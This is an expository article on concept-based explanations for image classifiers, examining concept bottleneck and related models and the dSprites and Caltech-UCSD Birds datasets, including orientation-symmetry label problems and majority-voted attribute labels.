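# dSprites and Caltech-UCSD Birds as tests of concept-based explanations

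## What is a concept-based explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check in the image. For a network that sorts photographs of birds by species, the explanation might consist of "red wing" and "curved beak", each with a score for how strongly the property is present.

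Older methods mostly explain an image classifier's output in terms of pixels. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. It can show that the wing region made a difference, but not whether the wing's colour, pattern or shape did. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly criticises pixel scores for not connecting to abstract properties, which are usually what people want to know about.

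To test concept-based explanations, researchers need images with recorded properties, and they have long used two datasets for this. In *dSprites*, Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) published 737,280 small pictures of a white square, ellipse or heart, which a program drew from known settings. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, usually called CUB, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) published 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Online workers labeled the photographs for attributes such as a blue belly.

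### Looking for concepts in a finished network

Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it. The best-known one uses concept activation vectors (CAVs), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. To study stripes, for example, an analyst runs photographs of striped objects and a batch of random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer, which are the numbers that the layer's units output. She then trains a linear classifier to tell the two batches apart from those activations. The classifier draws a flat boundary through the space of activations, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. To test whether the concept matters to a prediction, she checks whether the output for "zebra" goes up when the activations move slightly in the direction of the CAV.

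The analyst has to think of a concept such as stripes first, but some later methods don't require this. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) describes Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) as a method that cuts the images of a class into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts.

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, extracted a whole simpler model instead of single concepts. They approximate the trained network $f$ by two functions in a row:

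$$f(x) \approx q(p(x))$$

The function $p$ reads concept values out of the network's hidden layers. For each concept, a small classifier is trained on every layer, and $p$ uses the one that makes the fewest errors. The function $q$ is a decision tree or a logistic regression that maps those concept values to the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, because the aim is to copy the network rather than solve the task. Fidelity measures how closely the copy agrees with the original. The result is a rule from concepts to outputs, whereas most post-hoc methods produce a list of concepts with their importance.

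Both methods rely on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal or output values to see what information those values hold. The classifier behind a CAV is a probe. Probes can only find what the network has learned. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier. The probes got 9.3% of the CUB concept labels wrong, compared with 3.4% for networks trained directly on the concepts. So the ordinary network held a good deal of concept information without being trained on it, but it held less than the other networks did, or held some of it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

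### Predicting through concepts

Koh and colleagues drew the conclusion that one should build the concepts in. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts concepts and then predicts the label from those predictions:

x → c → y

A network $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$, and a second function $f$ turns the scores into a label, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The scores are the only input to $f$. The CUB model has 112 concepts, with a large image network for $g$ and a single linear layer for $f$, so the evidence for each species is a weighted sum of concept scores. Concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match the dataset's concept labels, and task accuracy is how often the final label is right. In an intervention, a person overwrites a score, for example by raising "red wing" from 0.2 to 1, and recomputes the label. Allowing interventions was one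 of the main reasons for building such models.

There are three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and, separately, fits $f$ on the true concept labels. At test time $f$ has to work with predicted scores, which it never met in training. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) counts this mismatch against the method.
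- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $f$ on the predictions of $g$, which removes the mismatch.
- Joint training fits both at once. It minimises the error on the label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts, so a small $\lambda$ favours the label.

The mismatch made almost no difference to accuracy on CUB, where Koh and colleagues report a species error of 24.0% with independent training and 24.3% with sequential training. Joint training reduced the error to 19.9%, close to the 17.5% of an ordinary network. But joint training also rewards $g$ for encoding the species itself. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that independent and sequential training give no such incentive. Leakage is information in a concept representation beyond the value of the concept it names.

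A CBM is also in trouble when its list of concepts is too short to determine the label. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed a variant for that situation. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept $i$, one for "present" ($\hat{c}_i^+$) and one for "absent" ($\hat{c}_i^-$). A score $\hat{p}_i$ between 0 and 1 mixes them:

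$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^-$$

The label predictor in a CEM receives the mixed vectors, not the scores. With $k$ concepts and vectors of length $m$, it works from $k \cdot m$ numbers, where a CBM has $k$. If the score for "red wing" is exactly 1 on two photographs, the vectors can still differ, because the network computes $\hat{c}_i^+$ separately from each image. Nothing prevents the "red wing" vector from also encoding the colour of the legs. A person who inspects a CEM's scores therefore sees only the mixing weights, whereas a CBM's scores are the numbers from which it predicts the label.

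Post-hoc and built-in methods overlap. For example, post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines, start from a trained network, score the concepts with concept activation vectors, and predict the label from those scores.

All of these methods need somebody to supply the concepts, or at least to name them afterwards. Research on disentanglement instead looks for a network that turns each image into a code, a list of numbers, in which every ground-truth factor has its own part. A ground-truth factor is a setting of the program that drew a synthetic image, recorded with the image. A perfectly disentangled code for dSprites images would have one number that changes only with the shape's horizontal position, another that changes only with its size, and so on. Training is typically unsupervised, meaning that the network never receives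 the factors, and the researcher compares the code with them afterwards. Somebody who had such a code would only need to name its parts.

### Concept accuracy, faithfulness and grounding

Given a photograph of a bird, a model might output 0.95 for "red wing" and then the name of a species. There are three separate things to check.

One question is whether the score matches the dataset's label for "red wing". This is called concept accuracy, and measuring it only requires comparing two columns of numbers.

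An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes and uses. If the explanation for the species is the red wing, then lowering the "red wing" score to 0 should change the output. This is a claim about the model rather than about birds. Koh and colleagues stress that they intervene on the predicted value of a concept inside the model, which differs from changing the property in reality.

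A concept score is grounded if it depends on the visible evidence that a person would use for that concept. For example, a grounded "red wing" score should fall if we paint the wing brown, but it should not change if we cover the feet.

A model can label a concept correctly without detecting it, as an invented example shows. Suppose the test set has 100 photographs of species A, which has a red wing and a black head, and 100 of species B, which has a brown wing and a grey head. From each photograph, the model computes only a number indicating whether the head is black. It outputs this number under the name "red wing" and separately passes it to the part that predicts the species. Its concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 200 out of 200.

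If we set the "red wing" score of a species-A photograph to 0 by hand, the answer is still A. The species never depended on that score, so the explanation "A, because of the red wing" is unfaithful. The score is not grounded either, as we can see by editing the photograph instead. Painting the wing brown leaves the score at 1, while painting only the head grey drops it to 0, even though the red wing is still visible.

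Suppose an engineer rewires the model so that the species does depend on the displayed score, as in a CBM. Setting the score to 0 now changes the answer to B, but the score still measures the head, not the wing. Testing fidelity would not reveal this problem, because an extracted model with the rule "A if the wing is red" agrees with the head-detecting network on all 200 photographs. Adding more photographs of the same sort would not help. Revealing the problem requires an image in which the two features don't occur together, such as a young bird of species A with a red wing and a head that has not yet turned black.

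Most researchers use a version of CUB in which all photographs of a species share the same concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model that recognises the species can therefore reach 100% concept accuracy with a lookup table from species to concepts, without detecting any concept in the image. They distinguish two failures. The label predictor may rely on information that the concepts do not express, or the concept scores may depend on image features that merely occur together with the concept. Their example of the second is a "curved beak" score that follows cues to the species as a whole. The label predictor learns to treat that score as evidence of species, so a person who inspects the beak and corrects the score is supplying a number with a different meaning from the one used in training.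 Koh and colleagues noted part of this problem in a 2020 footnote, warning that a model with spurious correlations can still show high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed.

Probes call for similar care, because information can be present in a model and go largely unused. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, leaving four of the ten foot shapes out of the training images and the list of concepts. A probe trained on the CEM's vectors for robots with the missing shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy. Yet the CEM made little use of this information, so an explanation of its decisions based on the probe's accuracy would have been wrong. Even with the listed concepts corrected, the CEM did not beat an ordinary network. A probe trained only on the familiar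 foot shapes was between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones, which suggests that the information was in a form that a model fitted to the familiar shapes could not reliably use.

Not everybody uses "faithful" in this way. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed a score for how far a concept representation can be trusted to represent the dataset's labels faithfully. They describe it as a generalisation of concept accuracy, and a high score would not show whether the model uses the concept.

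### Two datasets made for other purposes

Concept accuracy is measured against concept labels, so it requires labelled images. Grounding is hard to test without recorded locations for parts such as the wing, and CUB also provides these for 15 body parts. Such labels are expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues note that a task with $m$ concepts costs $m$ times as much to annotate, so there are few datasets to choose from. Of the 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 that they reviewed, 72 (59%) used CUB.

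| Dataset | Task | Papers (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 72 |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 |
| OAI | Severity of osteoarthritis | 6 |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 |
| DTD | Material textures | 4 |

dSprites is not among these ten most common datasets in the count, so it appeared in at most four of the papers. However, the count covers only CBMs, and dSprites is used mainly in disentanglement research.

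dSprites and CUB were both built for purposes other than testing explanations. Matthey and colleagues intended dSprites as "a unit test of disentanglement properties of unsupervised models". Wah and colleagues made CUB to advance the recognition of categories that closely resemble one another, such as the many kinds of sparrow, and methods for locating body parts. Computers were bad at this kind of recognition at the time, and the baseline published with CUB named the right species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs. Wah and colleagues included attributes to aid recognition, since many species can share one detector for a blue belly.

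dSprites comes with factors but no task, so Kazhdan and colleagues created one by training a network to name the shape. The network got every test image right, so they concluded that it must have learned shape. An extraction method that doesn't find shape in that network is clearly wrong. CUB already has a task, but it doesn't define how the attributes relate to the species. Their bird classifier was right on 82.7% of test photographs, and they had no independent way to know which concepts it had learned.

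## What does dSprites contain, and can its factors be read from the images?

Every dSprites image is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white shape on a black background. Matthey and colleagues drew the images with LÖVE, a framework for programming two-dimensional games. They list six factors:

| Factor | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | white | 1 |
| Shape | square, ellipse, heart | 3 |
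| Scale | 0.5 to 1, evenly spaced | 6 |
| Orientation | 0 to 2π (a full turn) | 40 |
| Horizontal position | 0 to 1 | 32 |
| Vertical position | 0 to 1 | 32 |

Colour never changes, so only five factors vary. The dataset contains every combination exactly once:

$$3 \times 6 \times 40 \times 32 \times 32 = 737{,}280$$

Matthey and colleagues added no noise, so the six settings determine every pixel. The images are also stored in order of their settings, so a researcher can calculate where any combination is in the file. Vertical position changes fastest, followed by horizontal position, orientation, scale and shape. The image 32 places after a given one usually shows the same shape moved one step to the side, and the image 1,024 places after it usually shows the shape turned by one step. The first 245,760 images are all squares.

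### What the full grid makes possible

The program that drew the images also produced the labels, so they contain no annotator errors. If a probe predicts the wrong scale from a network, the error comes from either the network or the probe.

The factors are also independent of one another. Exactly one sixth of the hearts and one sixth of the squares have the largest scale, so knowing the shape doesn't help in guessing the scale. In the full dSprites dataset, no factor can be a proxy for another the way the black head was for the red wing in the example of the two bird species. A network that encoded only the scale would predict the shape correctly a third of the time, no better than chance.

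Although the factors are independent of each other, a measurement taken from the pixels can depend on more than one of them. The number of white pixels grows with scale and can also differ between a square and a heart of the same scale, so a model could learn something about shape from that number without using the outline. The factors' independence also depends on using the whole grid, and researchers can deliberately remove it by selecting images in which, say, most hearts are large.

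The grid also contains pairs of images that differ in a single factor. Each image has 2 partners that differ only in shape, 5 only in scale, 39 only in orientation, 31 only in horizontal position and 31 only in vertical position. That makes 108 partners per image and almost 40 million pairs in total. If a model's "heart" score changes between two images that differ only in position, the score depends on something besides shape. Running the same check on a photograph of a bird would require editing the photograph, which might also change something else.

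Such pairs are also useful for training. In *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained networks to change one factor of an image, for example by moving a shape one step to the right, and used the altered images as additional training data. They started from only 830 images. A small classifier trained without the altered images got the shape wrong in 60.8% of test images, hardly better than the 66.7% expected from guessing. With the altered images, the error rate fell to 4.6%.

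The 60.8% also makes perfect scores on dSprites less impressive. Kazhdan and colleagues' network named every test shape correctly, but a large random training set contains close neighbours of nearly every test image, often the same shape moved by a single step. Withholding most combinations from training, as Zhang and colleagues did, makes the task much harder.

Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* that few images remain if a researcher holds most factors fixed. Only the two positions vary in 1,024 images, only scale and orientation in 240, and only scale and shape in 18. They consider these too few to train a model on. Each combination of factors occurs once and there is no noise, so getting more examples would require writing a new program.

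### A square looks the same after a quarter turn

The labels record the values the program used to draw each image, but we cannot always tell a shape's orientation by looking at it. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn.

Suppose that the 40 orientations are exactly 9° apart, running from 0° to 351°. A quarter turn is then 10 steps, and the squares with the labels 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° are one and the same image. Anybody who sees this image, person or network, can only pick one of the four labels and will be right a quarter of the time. An ellipse leaves two possible labels, so the best guess is right half the time. For a heart it is always right. Each shape makes up a third of the dataset, so the highest possible accuracy is

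$$\frac{1}{3}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{7}{12} \approx 58\%$$

A network with an orientation accuracy of 58% would have extracted all the information about orientation in the images. The dataset would also have only 430,080 different images, and the rest would be repeats.

Predicting the angle as a number makes the problem worse. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the labels that fit the image. For an upright square, those labels are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and their average is 135°. A square turned by 135° stands on its corner, so the prediction that minimises the error describes an image that looks quite different from the one shown.

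However, the orientations may be about 9.23° apart rather than 9°. Matthey and colleagues give them as "40 values in [0, 2 pi]", and square brackets normally mean that the range includes both ends. If the values are evenly spaced and include both 0 and 2π, there are 39 gaps between them, each of 2π/39. A quarter turn is then 9.75 steps and a half turn is 19.5, so no two squares in the dataset are exactly a quarter turn or a half turn apart. Only the first and last orientations coincide exactly for all three shapes, including the heart, because they are a full turn apart.

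With this spacing, the best possible accuracy is much higher, because a perfect image classifier would make errors only on the first and last orientations, where it would have to guess between two labels.

| Shape | Looks the same after | Best accuracy with 9° steps | Best accuracy with 9.23° steps | Closest distinct orientations with 9.23° steps appear to differ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | a full turn | 100% | 97.5% | 9.2° |
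| Ellipse | a half turn | 50% | 97.5% | 4.6° |
| Square | a quarter turn | 25% | 97.5% | 2.3° |

I would not expect anybody to read orientation like this by eye, as the last column suggests.

Turning a square by 10 steps rotates it 92.3°, which looks the same as rotating it 2.3°. If the square is 20 pixels wide, each corner appears to move by about half a pixel. Two squares that look almost identical can therefore have labels more than a quarter turn apart. A network could tell them apart only by small differences along the edges. If it did, its orientation accuracy would be high, but the score would not be grounded, because people don't judge orientation that way.

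Matthey and colleagues write that they chose the values so that "all pixel outputs were different". The sentence is about how small the steps are, so it may only mean that a single step always changes the image, which could be true with either spacing. If it means that no two images in the dataset are the same, it fits neither spacing. Steps of 9° would produce many repeats, and with 9.23° steps the first and last orientations would give the same image unless rounding errors in the drawing program changed a pixel.

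Later researchers describe the labels differently. Zhang and colleagues note that factors and images do not correspond one to one. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, report "degenerate orientation labels", and Shi (2026), in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, writes that symmetric shapes produce identical images under distinct labels. Shi's claim holds for a perfect square that can turn by any angle, but for the dataset's 40 angles it holds exactly only if a whole number of steps makes a quarter turn. For most tests, it matters little whether two images are identical or differ by a few edge pixels. Either way, a wrong orientation label for a square is poor evidence that a network or an explanation has failed.

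### Two ways to repair the labels

Scimeca and colleagues merged the labels that describe the same view. For example, they gave squares at 0, π/2, π and 3π/2 a single orientation label. This keeps all the images but makes orientation depend on shape. With 9° steps, squares would keep 10 orientation labels, ellipses 20 and hearts 40. A label of 198° could then only belong to a heart, while four sevenths of the images labelled 45° would be squares. Merging therefore loses the independence that made the dataset attractive, unless the researcher rebalances the images afterwards. With 9.23° steps, no square has turned by exactly π/2, so the researcher would also have to decide which labels are close enough to merge.

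Zhang and colleagues instead kept only the orientations between 0° and 90°. This leaves 10 orientations and

$$3 \times 6 \times 10 \times 32 \times 32 = 184{,}320$$

images. No two of the remaining squares look exactly the same unless they have the same label, and all the factors are still independent. The repair works for both spacings, because the tenth orientation is at 81° or 83°, short of a quarter turn. The price is three quarters of the data, including 30 of the 40 orientations of the heart, which had hardly any problem to begin with. The squares also keep a trace of theirs, since a square at 81° looks much more like one at 0° than one at 45°.

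### Is symmetry what makes orientation hard to learn?

Researchers have often used dSprites to test the β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short code and redraws the image from it. A penalty with weight β encourages the numbers in the code to be independent of one another, in the hope of disentangling the factors.

Orientation is the factor that models most often fail to recover. In July 2026, Shi compared a β-VAE with four modified versions, and in all five the numbers in the code correlated only weakly with orientation. Shi attributes this to the shapes' symmetries, which leave far fewer distinguishable orientations than the 40 that are labelled. The results come from the best of ten training runs, chosen by how accurately the networks reconstructed the images, so they don't show how the models perform on average.

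In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues showed that a good average can hide the failure. They trained a β-VAE on all of dSprites and scored how closely each number in the code kept to a single factor, and how closely each factor kept to a single number. The scores were 0.82 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect. They then tested the same network on images in which only two factors varied, and measured how well a linear model could predict those factors from the code:

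| Factors that varied | Score for linear prediction |
|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position | 0.996 |
| Scale and shape | 0.990 |
| Orientation and shape | 0.625 |
| Scale and orientation | 0.506 |

Both pairs of factors that included orientation did far worse than the others. When only scale and orientation varied, a single number in the code was active, and it followed scale. Gupta and colleagues draw only a qualitative conclusion from the pairs, because such small sets of images inflate their estimates of how much information the code contains about each factor. But a bias that raises the estimates can't explain why orientation came out worst.

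They suspect the symmetries but did not test this, and another of their experiments suggests a second cause, which is that a single number is a poor code for an angle. Angles of 1° and 359° look nearly the same, but their codes are far apart. In the experiment, they drew new images in which an object's hue varied around the colour circle. Every hue looks different, unlike every orientation of a square, but the β-VAE still split hue across two numbers. The better of the two removed only 67% of the uncertainty about hue, while their own method, which has a circular coordinate built in, removed 89%.

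The heart's orientation is also circular, so a network might encode it badly even though almost all of its labels can be read from the images. Reporting the scores for hearts separately would help distinguish the effect of circularity from that of symmetry. If orientation is hard to predict even for hearts, symmetry can't be the whole reason.

Researchers still avoid the problem by using only part of the dataset. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for separating factors that a network's code has mixed, using a version of dSprites with orientations limited to a quarter turn. The method did better than the β-VAEs it was compared with, although the code it started from only partly met the method's assumptions. Results like this don't show how a method performs across the full range of orientations, and they aren't directly comparable with scores from the full dataset.

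### What the images leave out

dSprites has no variation in colour, and this removes a cue that networks find very easy to use. Scimeca and colleagues added it by drawing each image in white, red, green and blue, which made 2,949,120 images. When colour, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label equally well in training, the networks relied mainly on colour. An explanation that wrongly credited shape would be easy to catch in that version, but the original images can't produce the situation at all.

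The shapes have no texture and the background is always black, so every white pixel belongs to the object. A model can't use the background to identify the shape, as a duck classifier can use water. Nothing covers the object either. In a photograph, a branch may hide a bird's red wing, and then it's unclear whether a model should report the wing as red. Each image contains only one object, so a model never has to work out which object a concept belongs to.

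There is also very little room to disagree about what the concepts in dSprites mean. The program's settings determine shape, scale and position, though one can reasonably ask whether a square turned by 90° has a different orientation from an unturned one. In Caltech-UCSD Birds, a person has to judge whether a greyish-blue belly counts as blue, or where the belly ends and the breast begins, and another person may judge differently.

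## What does CUB contain, and how were its attribute labels made?

Koh and colleagues note that each attribute label for a photograph in CUB comes from a single online worker who was not a bird expert. Most concept models don't learn from these labels directly. They use the same labels for every photograph of a species, which Koh and colleagues chose by majority vote over all photographs of that species.

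### The photographs and the questions

Wah and colleagues took their list of species from an online field guide and searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each one. They showed every image to several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove bad search results. Most species have 60 photographs. The photographs show birds flying, swimming and perching, some partly hidden by branches.

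The workers also drew a box around each bird and marked the positions of 15 body parts, or noted that a part wasn't visible. Five workers marked the parts in each photograph, and the published position is the median of their clicks. Finally, one worker per photograph answered 28 questions about the bird's appearance, which were based on a website for identifying birds. The question about belly colour, for example, has 15 possible answers. The questions have 312 possible answers in total, and CUB stores each answer as a yes-or-no attribute.

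Workers also rated their certainty as 1 (feature not visible), 2 ("guessing"), 3 ("probably") or 4 ("definitely"). Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that one rating covers a whole question. A worker who chose "probably" for a dagger-shaped beak may have been wavering between two pointed shapes, or may have had no idea. CUB also doesn't record which worker gave which answer, so researchers can't identify careless workers and discount their answers.

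A photograph can't show some of the attributes. Five of them are sizes in inches, such as "small (5–9 in)", and a close-up of a bird on a twig gives little sense of scale, so the worker has to guess or recognise what kind of bird it is.

### Misidentified birds and overlap with ImageNet

CUB's species labels contain errors too. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, had experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology go through the entire dataset, and they found 494 photographs labelled as the wrong species. Of these, 242 showed another of the 200 species and 252 showed a bird that isn't in CUB's list. Van Horn and colleagues put the error rate at about 4.4%, although 494 out of 11,788 is 4.2%.

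These mistakes also affect the concept labels. Majority voting gives every image with the same species label the same attributes, so a misidentified bird receives all the attributes of the wrong species.

It's perhaps surprising that there aren't more such errors. When Van Horn and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to identify sparrows from a choice of 37 species, the combined answer of ten workers was wrong more than 30% of the time. They attribute the dataset's lower error rate to Flickr, where 84% of the results for a given species were correct before anyone filtered them.

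Caltech, which hosts the dataset, also warns that some of CUB's photographs are in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images on which researchers often train a network before adapting it to a narrower task. Such a network may already have been trained on some of CUB's test photographs. The warning applies to Koh and colleagues' bird models, which started from a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet's labels name the object in the picture, so the network wouldn't have learned CUB's attribute labels this way, but it could still do better on the shared photographs. Caltech doesn't say how many there are.

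### From 312 attributes to 112 concepts

Koh and colleagues processed the labels in three steps:

1. They held a vote on every attribute within every species. If workers had marked the attribute in more than half of the photographs, all photographs of that species received the label "present". Otherwise, all of them received "absent".
2. They removed rare attributes, keeping only those that the vote had made present in at least 10 of the 200 species. This left 112.
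3. They split the photographs. Hugging Face's *Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB-200-2011)* gives the official division as 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs. Koh and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the training photographs, about 1,200, for validation. They used these to choose settings such as the learning rate, and then retrained the chosen models on all the training photographs, including the validation set.

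Suppose a species has 60 photographs and workers marked a red crown in 33 of them. That is more than half (55%), so all 60 photographs are labelled "red crown". The label changes for the other 27, whether the crown was out of view, the bird had no red on it or the worker made a mistake. If workers had marked three fewer red crowns, the share would have been exactly half, and all 60 photographs would have been labelled "no red crown".

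A model trained on the processed data gets no label for red crowns, because the second step removes that attribute. *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, from the software library PyTorch Concepts, lists all 312 attributes and the 112 that remain. The 112 include no red attribute for the crown, wing or any other part. They also exclude "curved beak" and Wah and colleagues' example of a blue belly. "Black crown" is still included, so the same arithmetic applies to it.

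Counting the attributes in the list by kind gives:

| Kind of attribute | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 239 | 82 |
| Pattern | 31 | 16 |
| Shape | 34 | 9 |
| Body size and beak length | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 312 | 112 |

The remaining colours are brown, grey, yellow, black, white and buff (a pale yellowish brown), plus blue for the forehead and crown only. Of the 14 body shapes, only "duck-like" and "perching-like" are left. "Hummingbird-like" was removed because CUB contains only four species of hummingbird. Removing rare attributes makes sense for training, since a network can't learn much from a handful of species, but a rare attribute is often what a birdwatcher would use to identify a bird.

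The 112 concepts also overlap a good deal, unlike the independent factors of dSprites. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of breast colour and underparts colour, which describe related regions of the bird.

Marcou and colleagues still use the 112 concepts and treat the set as complete, meaning that the concept labels determine the species. The vote makes this possible because it gives each species one set of labels, so any two species need to differ in only one label. They had to cut the list to 22 concepts to study models with missing concepts.

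### The case for voting, and its limits

Majority voting is very good at removing random errors. Suppose that every bird of a species has a black crown and that each worker reports it correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. One in five of the original labels would be wrong, but the chance of a wrong majority vote over 60 photographs would be less than one in a million. Voting also needs no new annotation. Koh and colleagues consider it mostly true for CUB that birds of one species share the same attributes. Collins and colleagues regard averages over a species as much less noisy than individual answers, but stress that the averages are not definitive truth.

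Voting works less well when several answers are defensible. Koh and colleagues mention that some workers call a belly red while others call it rufous, a reddish brown. Suppose that 27 workers choose red, 25 rufous and 8 orange. No colour gets more than half of the votes, so the species gets no belly colour, even though all 60 workers saw a reddish belly.

Voting also doesn't fix a mistake that most workers make. Van Horn and colleagues found that simply averaging workers' answers about species doesn't converge on the right one. Naming the colour of a belly takes less expertise than telling sparrows apart, so I expect voting to do better on attributes, though with the same limit.

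The main drawback is that the vote also removes real differences between birds of the same species. Male red-winged blackbirds are black with a red patch on the wing, while females are streaky brown. If most of the photographs show males, the vote labels the females black as well. Koh and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions for sex, age, and parts hidden from view.

A less drastic way to combine the answers is to vote within smaller groups. Van Horn and colleagues' dataset, NABirds, divides species into "visual categories" where sex, age or plumage clearly changes a bird's appearance, so males and females needn't share a label. Another way is to keep the average instead of rounding it, as Collins and colleagues did in some of their experiments. In a simple version of this, the species with 33 red crowns out of 60 would get a label of 0.55. This label reflects the workers' disagreement,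 but it is still the same for every photograph of the species, including those in which the crown is plainly red.

### How often do the two kinds of label agree?

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues compared the class-level labels, which come from the vote, with the per-image labels, which are the original workers' answers. They did this for every pairing of the 11,788 photographs with the 112 concepts, about 1.3 million pairs. The labels agreed in about 82% of pairs and conflicted in the other 240,000 or so.

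Workers' uncertainty explains little of the disagreement between the two labels. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the answers with the highest certainty rating, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%, which implies about 80% agreement among the rest. They conclude that the mismatch is structural, but a worker can be certain and wrong, particularly about the difference between buff and brown, so the result doesn't rule out annotator error.

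The 18% is also not an error rate for either kind of label. When a worker reports a brown belly and the species label differs, the worker may have made a mistake, or the bird may be unusual for its species.

Saralajew and colleagues identify three causes:

- **The part isn't visible.** The species label may be "grey legs" even though the photograph cuts off the legs. Agreement is lowest for features that are hard to see, such as the shape of the tail.
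- **Birds of one species differ.** The vote imposes the majority's appearance on the rest, as with the female blackbirds.
- **The worker made an error.** In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker nevertheless described the body and tail.

In about 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker marked the concept as present but the species label is "absent". Hidden parts alone can't easily explain this, because a worker who can't see the legs and therefore doesn't mark them as grey creates the opposite kind of conflict. Variation within a species can produce the more common kind, and so can a vote split between similar colours.

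Hidden parts may still affect the species label through the vote. Suppose the legs are visible in 28 of 60 photographs and all 28 workers correctly mark them as grey. If the other 32 photographs count as votes against grey legs, the species label is "absent" and conflicts with all 28 correct answers. If they don't count, the vote is unanimous and the label is "present". Koh and colleagues don't say in their description of the vote which method they used.

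It would be a mistake to conclude that "absent" labels are less reliable than "present" ones. There are many more of them, so they can cause more conflicts in total even if each one is more likely to be right. Suppose that a quarter of the species labels are "present", which is what we would get if each species had exactly one concept from each of the 28 questions. Saralajew and colleagues' figures would then imply roughly the following shares of all pairs:

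| | Species label "present" | Species label "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker marked it present | 19% | 12% |
| Worker marked it absent | 6% | 63% |

On these numbers, workers contradict about 26% of the "present" labels and 15% of the "absent" ones. The "absent" labels would be less reliable than the "present" ones only if more than about 36% of all species labels were "present".

The table also shows that much of the 82% agreement is easy to achieve, because in most pairs both labels record only that a bird lacks some colour or pattern. Of the concepts that workers marked as present, the species label would mark more than a third as absent.

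### Asking people for probabilities

Neither kind of label can show that a belly is somewhere between grey and buff, or that a tail behind a branch is probably notched. Collins and colleagues therefore collected new labels for some of CUB's test photographs and called the result CUB-S. They recruited 89 people through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person answered all 28 questions about two photographs, for a total of 4,984 answers. For each question, participants selected every option they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each one was.

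The answers show that some questions are much harder than others. For eye colour, nearly everyone gave probabilities that added up to about 100%. The totals varied more for the colour of the upperparts, partly because a bird can have several colours there and participants could give each a high probability. Concept models had misclassified about half of the photographs, so CUB-S is probably harder than CUB as a whole.

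People's probabilities aren't necessarily accurate, however. Participants most often answered 0% or 100%, and their answers also clustered at 50%, where the bars started. Compared with the averages of the original CUB answers for each species, they underestimated small probabilities and overestimated large ones. Some of that gap may come from the averages, since a participant who can't see a bird's tail is right to be unsure of its shape, even if the species nearly always has a notched one. But Collins and colleagues also found clear mistakes when they checked answers by hand.

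CUB-S also raises doubts about the list of 112 concepts. Participants gave a substantial share of their probability to attributes that Koh and colleagues had filtered out, so the standard list omits things people see in the photographs. Participants also rarely chose buff, even where it was appropriate, yet 13 of the 112 concepts describe buff parts. The original workers must have chosen buff fairly often for those concepts to remain after the vote. The two groups of non-experts seem to have used the same vocabulary differently, although the different ways of entering answers may partly explain this.

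People take considerably longer to give probabilities than yes-or-no answers, so labelling all of CUB this way would be expensive. CUB-S covers at most 178 of the 5,794 test photographs, which is enough to test how a model responds to uncertain labels but far too few to train one.

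## What can be tested when the rule from concepts to labels is known?

Even with flawless attribute labels, CUB would have no known rule from attributes to species, so researchers could not use one to check an explanation such as "the network named this species because of the bird's grey crown". On dSprites, the experimenter chooses the task and therefore knows the rule. Kazhdan and colleagues tried CME, their extraction method, on both datasets.

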